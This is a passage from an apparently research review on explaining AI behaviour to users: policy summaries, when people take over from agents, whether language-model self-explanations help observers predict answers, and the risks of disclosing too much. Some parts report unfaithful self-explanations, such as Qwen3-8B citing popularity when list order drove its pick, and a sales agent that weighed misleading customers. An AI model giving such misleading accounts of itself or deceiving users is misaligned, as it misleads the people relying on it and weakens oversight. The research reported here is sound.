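Participants then saw either a written or a video summary of an agent and tried to pick out that agent from three short videos. They did this three times, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary on any question. On one question, people with written summaries were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008). Participants' preference for text is therefore weak evidence that it gave them a better mental model. Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each written claim with a clip that demonstrates it, which would also let users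 check the claim.

### Summarising a team of agents

Users who supervise several agents also need to know which ones work together and in what order they complete tasks. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) shows this with a Hasse diagram. Each box contains a task and the agents that complete it, and an arrow from one box to another means the first task comes before the second. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is uncertain. For example, robots 1 and 2 might have to clear a road together before robot 3 can rescue a victim, while robot 4 could put out a fire at any point.

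In a study, 20 people used both this method and separate flowcharts for each robot. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the flowcharts. The questions covered which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. With the flowcharts, people had to work out which robots cooperated. The flowcharts also highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks separately, and these sequences did not necessarily fit together into the team's most likely plan.

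The diagram's own contribution is uncertain because the new method also gave people a table of which agents did which tasks and a list of rules about task order. People rated the new method significantly higher than the flowcharts on only one of seven qualities, completeness. Written summaries had the opposite result, since people liked them better but did not use them more accurately.

Each diagram describes a single episode, and users in the study saw the three most common plans from 100 episodes. Showing the most common plans may not work for larger teams. With nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so no plan was more common than any other.

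### Whether people know when to take over

Most of these experiments measured understanding by asking people to predict an agent's actions, recognise the agent or answer questions about it. Someone could do all of that and still rely on the agent too much. Amir and Amir's participants chose an agent to play on their behalf, which is closer to reliance, but this is a single decision and does not involve overriding the agent.

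Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, came closest to measuring reliance, by asking people when they would take control. They call a state critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all the actions by more than a set amount. In one study, 72 people considered a policy for Pong, a game in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. One group learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. The others saw a set of states that the policy supposedly treated as critical, with its action in each. The researchers had made one set correct and put a particular fault in each of the rest. Everyone then said whether they would take over in six situations, only two of which were truly critical.

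People who had seen the correct set tended to take over less in the two critical situations than those who knew only the win rate. But almost half of them still took over, even though they had just seen the policy act correctly in similar situations. The examples seem to have reduced this underreliance only a little.

Seeing the policy make a mistake had a clearer effect. Participants who saw one trusted the policy significantly less and took over more often than those who had seen the correct set, including in a situation where the paddle still had plenty of time to reach the ball (p < 0.01). They seem to have learned where the policy failed and also concluded that it was bad in general.

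The most dangerous fault was a critical state missing from one set, which implied that the policy did not identify it as a state where it needed to act. Participants' trust ratings for this set were not significantly lower than for the correct set, and they were only slightly more inclined to take over (p = 0.11). With about 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect, but people may also struggle to notice what a summary leaves out.

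In their main study, Huang and colleagues used policies that had learned to play. They report that people who saw the critical states developed more appropriate trust than people who watched the policy play, as measured by both their ratings and their decisions to take control.

HIGHLIGHTS has the same limitation because it also relies on the agent's own value estimates. If a driving agent has not learned that a pedestrian crossing mid-road matters, it will assign about the same value to every action there, and the summary will leave that situation out. Developers could guard against this by asking people who know the task to list the critical situations, then showing what the agent does in each one.

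## Explanations that help users predict the AI's behaviour

A policy summary draws on many of an agent's actions, but users of chatbots and classifiers are more likely to see an explanation of a single answer. Such an explanation can improve their mental model only if it also helps them predict other answers. For example, a loan officer who reads that an AI rejected an applicant because of a short employment history should be able to guess how it would treat a similar applicant with ten years in the same job. In 2026, several research groups tested whether explanations make such guesses more accurate, and their results conflict.

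### Two sources of explanations

A feature attribution identifies the parts of an input that most affected the AI's output. A common way to find them is to change or remove one part at a time and measure how much the output changes. Software can then highlight the words that mattered, as in the hotel-review experiments, or draw a bar chart of how each detail counted for or against the result.

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. The model may write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards, which they call a post-hoc explanation. They call an explanation faithful if it describes what determined the answer. Both kinds are text from the same model and can be fluent and plausible without being faithful.

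*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A user who believed the explanation would have expected the same choice whatever the order.

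### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Nobody usually knows the real cause of a model's answer, so researchers can't check an explanation against it directly. They can check whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model does next. This test of counterfactual simulatability works as follows:

1. The AI answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Researchers change the question slightly.
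3. An observer sees the original question, the AI's answer and the changed question, and predicts how the AI will answer the changed one.
4. The observer makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.
5. The researchers put the changed question to the AI and score both predictions.

The observer has to predict the AI's answer even if it is wrong. The explanation is worth the difference it makes to the observer's accuracy:

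simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

In an invented example, an AI judges that a 45-year-old man with chest pain and normal blood pressure does not have heart disease. In the changed question, he is 65. An observer who has seen only the first answer might expect the AI to say no again. If the explanation gives his age as the main reason, the observer has reason to predict a yes. If it mentions only his blood pressure, the observer will probably still predict a no. If the AI then says yes, only the explanation that cited his age has helped the observer predict its answer.

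Suppose the researchers repeat this with 100 pairs of questions:

| | Right with explanation | Wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without explanation** | 65 | 5 |
| **Wrong without explanation** | 14 | 16 |

The observer is right 70 times without the explanations and 79 times with them, a gain of nine percentage points. There were only 30 errors to remove, so some researchers also report a normalised gain:

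normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Here it is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, so the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors overall. Both figures are averages, and they don't show the five cases in this example where an explanation changed a right prediction to a wrong one.

### What observers gained

Hong and Roth (January 2026) reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that self-explanations help both people and AI observers predict a model's behaviour. They gave language models yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They then changed the questions in seven ways, for example by replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. Explanations raised a weaker AI observer's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

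The 28 people in the study gained far less. Their accuracy at predicting the answers of GPT-4, now a very old model, rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The effect ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six, depending on how the researchers changed the question.

The contrast may arise partly because the AI observers could apparently decline to guess, while people had to guess every time. Without explanations, the weaker AI observer was right on only 40.5% of one set of questions, where random guessing would have scored about 50%. Some of its gain may therefore come from guessing more often once it had an explanation. An AI observer also made the same predictions as people on only about 60% of the questions they both answered, so results from AI observers are a poor guide to how much a person would gain.

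*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) reports a larger test that used only AI observers. It asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements from short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit. Each question was paired with another from the same set of real records that differed in one or two details. Five other models or versions served as observers for all 7,000 pairs.

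Every model's explanations raised observers' accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% once normalised. With GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.1% with them. Observers could not have scored perfectly because the models' answers sometimes varied between runs. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers calculated that the best possible observer could have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured.

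The averages include some serious failures. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. On moral dilemmas like this, explanations removed only 6% of observers' errors on average, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased errors by 30%.

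#### Explaining unusual behaviour

In August, Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit when the behaviour was strange. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected responses. For each one, the investigator edited the prompt in several ways and sampled up to 30 new answers per edit to find out what had caused the response.

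One investigation began when Gemma-3-27B said that a short piece of code generated random numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. Renaming the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error rate from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, but removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. An observer who reads the conversation has to work out which of these edits would change the model's behaviour.

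The researchers counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. Five AI observers made predictions from the conversation alone, then again after reading the model's explanation of what it had done. The explanations did not improve the observers' predictions for either model the researchers tested this way, Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

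The researchers then trained the two models to explain their own behaviour better, using the investigator's reports as examples. The trained explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, these explanations made specific, confident claims about what would change the behaviour, and the claims were often wrong. A strong observer could already predict well from the conversation, so believing these claims was more likely to make its predictions worse. No people took part, so it is unclear whether human readers would respond more like the weak observers or the strong ones.

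Tools that look inside the model did no better. The researchers tested three that translate a model's internal activity into words or lists of concepts, and none helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of an edit. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

### Why the results conflict

| | Hong and Roth, January | Mayne and colleagues, February | Karvonen and colleagues, August |
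|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's task** | General-knowledge questions | Judgements from short profiles | Open-ended requests with unexpected responses |
| **Change** | New wording, facts or conditions | One or two details | An edit that seemed likely to matter |
| **Observers** | 28 people, two AI models | Five AI models | Five AI models |
| **Gain from untrained explanations** | People 2 points, AI about 15 to 32 | 4 to 11 points | None |

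The choice of model probably isn't the reason. Qwen3-8B appeared in both of the later studies, and its explanations removed 29% of observers' errors on the short profiles but none on the unusual behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because Karvonen and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. But the Gemma models in the February study had no such reasoning either, and most of their explanations were about as useful as those of other models.

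Differences between observers explain part of the conflict. Weaker observers gained more in the February study too, where three of them improved by 11 to 12 points and the two strongest by about 5. But on the unusual behaviour, even weak observers gained nothing from the untrained explanations, so observer strength cannot account for the whole conflict.

Some of the measured gain from explanations comes from correcting the observers' habits, which human users may not share. Without explanations, observers in the February study often wrongly expected a changed detail to alter the AI's answer. The strongest observer made this mistake on 17% of the questions where the answer stayed the same, and the weakest on 39%. Explanations cut these rates to 12% and 20%. In the January study, explanations mostly had the opposite effect, making AI observers less likely to assume that the model would repeat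 its first answer.

The biggest difference is probably the task. A short profile has only a few details, so an explanation that names the important ones covers most of the changes a researcher could make. A long conversation has many possible causes, and an explanation may omit the one that the researcher's edit affects. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the type of task accounts for the contrast with the February results.

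They made prediction harder still by selecting responses that the investigator did not expect, so the most obvious explanation was less likely to be right. The edits that had no effect were also ones the investigator had thought promising enough to test. On the short profiles, by contrast, a plausible reason for the AI's answer was often good enough.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements produced a normalised gain of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The difference was small but consistent across all five model families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. About nine-tenths of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, so a gain in prediction is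 weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, provide further evidence that the task matters, and that an explanation of one obvious influence is much easier to improve than an explanation of everything that might matter. They trained models to write reasoning from which an AI observer could predict the models' answers. In some tests, they planted a cue in the question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and the observer had to judge whether it had influenced the model. Training improved the observer's score by 35 points on these tests, but raised accuracy by only two points on more general changes to the questions.

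#### Asking about a specific change

Models may be better at answering a narrow question about themselves than at giving a general explanation. Karvonen and colleagues also trained their two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved substantially, including on a kind of test they hadn't been trained on. They came close to the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same conversations from the outside.

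This does not show that the models learned to examine themselves. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on data about their own behaviour and on data about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model predicted its own.

Instead of predicting how a changed detail would affect a chatbot's answer, a user can often change the detail and ask again. This is only practical when the user has a particular detail in mind and the request is easy to repeat. A single retry may also mislead, since even the model that misread the random-number code was occasionally right with the same prompt.

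### Which kind of explanation helps most

In June, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared feature attributions with self-explanations in the same test. Three small language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and an AI observer had to predict, word for word, the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions and no human observers.

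| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8 to 9 |
| Short justification after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Influential text, rewritten more fluently by an AI | 2 |
| Most influential words alone | −1 to 1 |

Isolated words barely helped the observer, which is a problem for the many tools that explain a decision by highlighting words. Fluent writing did not help much either. An explanation that named the key sentence in a fixed, rather stilted form was far more useful than a smoother one based on the same attribution method.

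The large gain from step-by-step reasoning may not carry over to other tasks. Both questions were about the same passage, so reasoning about the first could contain information that helped with the second. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The observer then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer to a question about when the Eastern office was founded. When Hong and Roth gave the observer one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers, most of the gain remained. For Llama-3's reasoning, it fell from 24 points to 18.

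Other experiments did not produce the same ranking. In the January study, step-by-step reasoning and short justifications were about equally useful to AI observers. In the February study, short explanations were more useful than the models' raw reasoning, which was over five times as long. Developers should therefore test formats on their own task before choosing one, preferably with the people who will read the explanations.

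### From prediction to reliance

Predicting what an AI will say is different from knowing whether it will be right, but an explanation can help with both if it gives a reason the user recognises as bad. If the AI rejects an applicant because of a short employment history, the loan officer might know that the applicant took parental leave and override the rejection. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

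When people read explanations, their confidence may rise much more than their understanding. In the January study, participants rated their confidence in their predictions at 3.21 out of 5 without explanations and 4.38 with them, but their accuracy barely changed. Some of this increase may come from considering the question a second time. But participants' comments show how an explanation could convince them without helping. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would consider police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the changed question.

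#### Whether explanations expose mistakes

Ideally, a bad explanation would alert the user to a bad answer. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested this with 218 people who rated six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score that they believed came from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five details, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score.

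The researchers designed the charts so that anyone who compared one with the applicant's CV could see the mistakes. For example, one applicant had an above-average final grade, spoke fluent English and was an expert in Microsoft Office. The chart for the inaccurate score showed the grade as a strong negative, the English as a negative and the Office skills as only a slight positive.

The researchers expected this mismatch to violate people's expectations and lead them to discount the score. People did find inaccurate scores more surprising than accurate ones, and this surprise was associated with lower trust, but the charts did not increase the surprise. The charts made little difference to how closely people followed accurate scores, but people who saw a chart with an inaccurate score stayed closer to that score than people who saw no chart.

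This comparison came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, which may be why they gave its mistakes more weight. People can use a chart to spot an error only if they compare it with the CV, and an explanation may discourage them from checking, as it seemed to in the fact-checking experiment.

#### Wrong explanations for right answers

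An explanation can do harm even when the AI's answer is correct. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The participants first classified six photographs alone, then 12 with or without help, and finally another six alone. The AI's advice was always right, but one group received explanations that described features of the wrong style. The researchers chose features that participants could not rule out by looking at the photograph.

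| Group of 40 people | With help | Alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had the AI's help, people given incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than people given correct ones. The AI's advice was always correct, so the incorrect explanations seem to have caused some underreliance. But people given incorrect explanations did about as well as those who saw the advice with no explanation.

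When people did the task alone on the final six photographs, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The first group scored almost the same as people who had seen only advice, and 12 points higher than people who had never had the AI's help. The researchers conclude that incorrect explanations also damage people's ability to do the task alone, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

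The clearest sign of harm came at the end, when people described the three styles in their own words. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen only advice (p = 0.046), but not significantly lower than either of the other groups. They had apparently learned to recognise some buildings while picking up false ideas about what distinguished the styles. The study took about 15 minutes, so it does not show whether these ideas would last.

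The experiment could not measure overreliance because the AI was never wrong. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, used an AI that could make mistakes. They asked 136 people with varying knowledge of birds to identify species from photographs, before and after seeing the AI's advice with either a written explanation or similar example pictures. Incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. Developers therefore need to check an AI's explanations separately from its answers.

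## What goes wrong when too much is disclosed

Even an accurate disclosure can do harm. Extra detail can distract people from a mistake they would otherwise have noticed, or make them doubt a system that works. People who see frequent warnings can learn to ignore them. And someone whose interests conflict with the AI's can use the disclosed information against it.

### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

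Some AI models are simple enough to show in full. A linear regression model, for example, multiplies each detail of a case by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing these weights helps people use such a model. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model's predictions.

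In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model used either two details of each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

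The researchers chose the last two apartments to expose a flaw in the model. It added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

People who saw the weights of the two-detail model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-detail model's predictions followed that model, even though the two-detail model was more accurate than they were. Seeing the weights also made the model's biggest mistake harder to catch. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003).

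A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to typical US levels, produced the same pattern. In both experiments, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price for a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw two possible reasons. Pricing an apartment unaided may have made people notice its odd layout before the weights could distract them. Or people in the earlier experiments may have anchored on their own guess of what the model would predict, because that guess was still on the screen when they gave their estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-detail model guessed its predictions most accurately, so when it overpriced an apartment,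 their anchor may have been too high.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step and used only the two-detail model. Again, people who saw the weights did worse on unusual apartments (p < 0.001), so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, people corrected the model's price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

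Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. The first two experiments support this, because people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model and at pricing ordinary apartments. But in the fourth experiment, a display with only two weights was enough to make people miss the error. The weights may instead have made the inflated price look justified by showing that three bathrooms added $1,050,000. The researchers did not record what participants looked at, so both explanations are still possible.

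The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, having users make their own estimate first, and flagging unusual cases. Flagging has the most direct evidence, but the researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong. A real system would need a second model to detect unusual cases, which would sometimes flag ordinary ones. People who make their own estimate first may cling to it.

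### Losing trust in a system that works

Detail can also unsettle people who were content with a system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied this with the E-meter, a dial that showed how positive or negative a text was. The E-meter added up weights for 600 words that signal emotion, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

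In their main experiment, 41 people wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Some saw only the dial, while others also saw each word coloured according to its effect on the score. Afterwards, participants rated how positive their writing was, how positive the E-meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the E-meter was. The gap between the first two ratings shows how far the E-meter departed from what the writer expected. The researchers' fitted equation was:

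perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap − 1.41 × colour + 1.06 × gap × colour

Here colour is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the rest. The equation gives these ratings:

| Gap between the writer's view and the E-meter's | Dial only | Dial and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The colours lowered the rating when writers agreed with the E-meter and raised it when they disagreed. Writers who agreed had no reason to doubt the E-meter until the colours showed its mistakes. One participant wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw that the E-meter had counted "thrilled" as very positive. Writers who disagreed could at least see how the E-meter had reached its score, and that it had scored some of the words correctly.

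Some of the loss of trust was justified, because the E-meter did ignore context. But people with the wrong idea of how it worked also lost trust because they mistook correct details for faults. In interviews reported in *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), several students objected that the E-meter treated "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of the word to low mood. Others assumed that the score was a simple ratio of positive to negative words, so they suspected an error when one strongly negative word outweighed several mildly positive ones.

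People may not know in advance how much detail they want. In another experiment, 74 people expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate, but after using both, they split 37 to 37 over which they preferred. Thirteen described the colours as distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

Springer and Whittaker propose progressive disclosure, an idea from early word processors, which hid advanced controls from beginners. The E-meter would start with only the dial and a button for asking how it calculated the rating. The first press would show a one-sentence explanation, the second would highlight a few influential words, and later presses would reveal the rest. They did not test this design. They also measured opinions instead of decisions, so their results do not show whether people who see too much detail would stop following a system's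 good advice.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

Many chatbots attach the same disclaimer to every answer, whatever the topic or risk. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reviews earlier research on warnings and describes how people can start to ignore a message they see repeatedly. A disclaimer may even increase trust if readers take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty. Lai and Tan saw a similar effect, in which people followed an AI more after reading that it was only 50% accurate.

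False alarms make the problem worse, because people respond less to an alarm that has often proved needless (the cry-wolf effect). *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation in AI code review and found signs of it in reviewers' behaviour, but no matching decline in the language of their reviews. The approval rate changed steadily, without sudden jumps that might show when reviewers stopped paying attention. But a steady change could have other causes, such as a change in the quality of the code.

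A short experiment can easily miss habituation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates two parts of a tool's effect at a given decision, t:

τ_t = δ_t + Δ_t

Here τ_t is the effect on someone who has been using the tool all along, δ_t is the immediate effect, and Δ_t is the difference that habituation makes. Suppose a disclaimer raises the share of people who check an answer by 30 percentage points when they first see it, but by only 5 points after they have seen it a hundred times. Habituation has then removed 25 points of the immediate effect. A single-session experiment would measure only the immediate effect of 30 points.

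Developers can reduce the problem by warning less often and more accurately. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. A disclaimer on every answer is needless 95% of the time. A detector that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would produce 135 warnings, 40 of them (30%) justified. The user would see far fewer warnings and have more reason to take each one seriously.

But ten wrong answers would carry no warning, and users might take that to mean the answers are right. A detector must also be considerably better than chance. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges that barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones led people to reject many good moves.

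### Strategies that a partner can exploit

When a person and an AI have different goals, the person may use knowledge of the AI's strategy to exploit it. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows when this benefits the person. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

A partner known to cooperate every time invites defection, which earns 5 points a round instead of 3. A partner known to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move is harder to exploit, because each defection brings a defection in return. Whether cooperation pays against this partner depends on δ, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. The totals for three possible plans are:

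- **Always cooperate:** 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)
- **Always defect:** 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)
- **Alternate, defecting first:** 5 + 0 + 5δ² + 0 + … = 5 / (1 − δ²)

Cooperating does at least as well as constant defection when δ is 1/2 or more, but it matches alternation only when δ is 2/3 or more. At a weight of 0.6, for example, alternating earns 7.8 points and cooperating earns 7.5. At 0.8, cooperation is the best reply to the copying partner:

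| Player's plan (δ = 0.8) | Partner always cooperates | Partner copies the last move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Always defect | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 20.6 | 13.9 |

Developers can safely announce a strategy if someone who knows it still does best by cooperating. Announcing the copying rule may even help, since the other player won't have to defect to discover it. But a player who also knows which round is the last can defect in that round without punishment, so developers may want to keep the length of the game private. Similarly, if customers know that a customer service agent always offers a discount after a second complaint, they have a reason to complain twice.

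People might also behave differently just because they know their partner is a machine. In Anwar and Georgalos's study, participants cooperated with an AI about as much as others did with a human, but the AI usually announced that it would punish defection, so it was not easy to exploit.

Evidence from teamwork is mixed. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies of people working with AI. In one study, people felt less emotional trust in an AI newcomer than in a human one, especially in two-person teams, even though they considered the two about equally competent. In another, people who believed their teammates were machines viewed them more positively and coordinated better. Members of these teams shared a goal, so neither result shows whether people are more willing to exploit a machine than a person.

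### Gaming and copying a model

People whom an AI assesses can also use what its developers disclose to game it. Gaming means changing the input to get a better result without changing what the model is supposed to measure. For example, a seller who knew that the apartment model added $350,000 per bathroom could squeeze in an extra one, which would raise the valuation far more than the apartment's real value.

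Knowing how a model works helps testers find its flaws, but it also helps others exploit them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they point out that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they could not see. A fraudster could learn which words to avoid from the guidelines that Lai, Liu and Tan wrote to help people spot fake reviews.

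Changing behaviour in response to a disclosed rule is not always gaming. A loan applicant who learns that existing debts count against them and pays some off becomes a safer borrower. But if they learn that applications sent in the morning score better, they can send theirs earlier without becoming any safer. Developers can therefore explain a model more freely when people can raise their scores only by improving the outcome it predicts.

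Explanations can also help a competitor copy a model. The two-detail apartment model has this form:

price = constant + a × bathrooms + b × floor area

A linear model that prices apartments by floor area and number of bathrooms has three unknown numbers, so someone could work them all out from three exact predictions for suitably different apartments. An explanation that divided a single price into the constant and the amounts due to bathrooms and floor area would reveal all three at once. Larger models are much harder to copy, but a detailed explanation still gives the copier more information than an answer alone.

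Rounding and limiting the number of questions each person can ask both slow copying. Developers can also reserve full details for staff and auditors. But rounding and withholding details affect honest users too. An applicant who receives only a vague explanation may be unable to spot that the bank used the wrong income figure.

### Showing a negotiating partner the AI's reasoning

Negotiators normally keep some of their thinking private. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI reveals its thinking. They had 290 people talk to an AI agent in one of five situations. In two, the participant was a job candidate negotiating a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. Most participants occasionally saw the AI's internal reasoning during the conversation, and the rest never did.

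One negotiation was zero-sum, with every agreement splitting the same 8,400 points. In the other, which the researchers call low-stakes, the start date was worth three times as much to the manager as to the candidate, so both could gain from a trade. If the start moved from 1 June to 1 August, the candidate lost 800 points and the manager gained 2,400. If the manager then added $5,000 to the salary, 1,500 points moved from the manager to the candidate. Overall, the candidate gained 700 points and the manager 900.

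Revealing the AI's reasoning lowered the points scored in the zero-sum negotiation and raised them in the low-stakes one. This may be because the reasoning shows the AI's goals, which helps the two sides find a trade where one exists. No such trade existed in the zero-sum version, so visible reasoning could only have moved points from one side to the other or caused more negotiations to fail. In both versions, participants who could see the reasoning felt they had achieved less of what they wanted and rated the AI as less truthful.

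The other three situations gave the AI a reason to conceal something. In one, a sales agent could profit by hiding that a product did not suit the customer. When its reasoning was visible, an AI judge rated the agent more truthful, but participants rated it less truthful. They may have reacted to evidence that the agent had considered misleading them, even if it then told the truth. Their lower trust may have been reasonable, since the agent had a motive to deceive them.

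These results are tentative because the researchers' method maps likely causal links among many measurements without testing whether each one is statistically significant. Also, only about a fifth of participants had an AI with hidden reasoning, roughly a dozen people in each situation. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should adjust transparency to the situation instead of maximising it. For example, a negotiating agent could disclose which issues matter most to it but not the worst deal it would accept.

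### Choosing what to show and when

Kargarnovin and colleagues similarly conclude that transparency in AI teammates works best when it is selective and well timed. In the studies they reviewed, explanations were more useful when there was a specific reason for them, such as low confidence, a complex situation, a high-risk action or an audit. The right amount also depended on the user. In a robotics study, explanations improved novices' performance but slowed experts down.

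The review did not assess the quality of the studies, and only 13 of them were mainly about explanation and transparency. Its suggested triggers also have weaknesses. An explanation that appears only when the AI's confidence is low will not appear when the AI is confidently wrong. Users who don't ask will miss information shown only on request, and in one of the reviewed studies, optional advice had little effect on people who routinely skipped it.

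Users could also choose the level of detail. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, tested this with 124 current and former business analysts and editors at a US intelligence agency, who counted the errors in written passages with an AI's help. A simple display gave one suggested count. A detailed display gave six, and users had to work out which to prefer from a dense table of statistics. Half the participants could choose between the displays, and 68% of those chose the simple one.

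People assigned the simple display did worst. Those who could choose a display, whichever one they picked, did about as well as people assigned the detailed one. In an earlier experiment by Hood, 47 analysts counting cars in satellite images averaged 3.9 errors with the detailed display and 6.1 with the simple one.

This seems to contradict the apartment experiments, since a table full of numbers made people more accurate. But Hood's AI produced random suggestions that were right only on average, so relying on any one of them could not have helped much. People who saw the detailed display also did not follow the suggestions more closely, so the table, or the act of choosing, may have prompted them to count more carefully. The experiments give some reason to offer a choice, but they do not show that it helps people tell good advice from bad.

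### What users are owed

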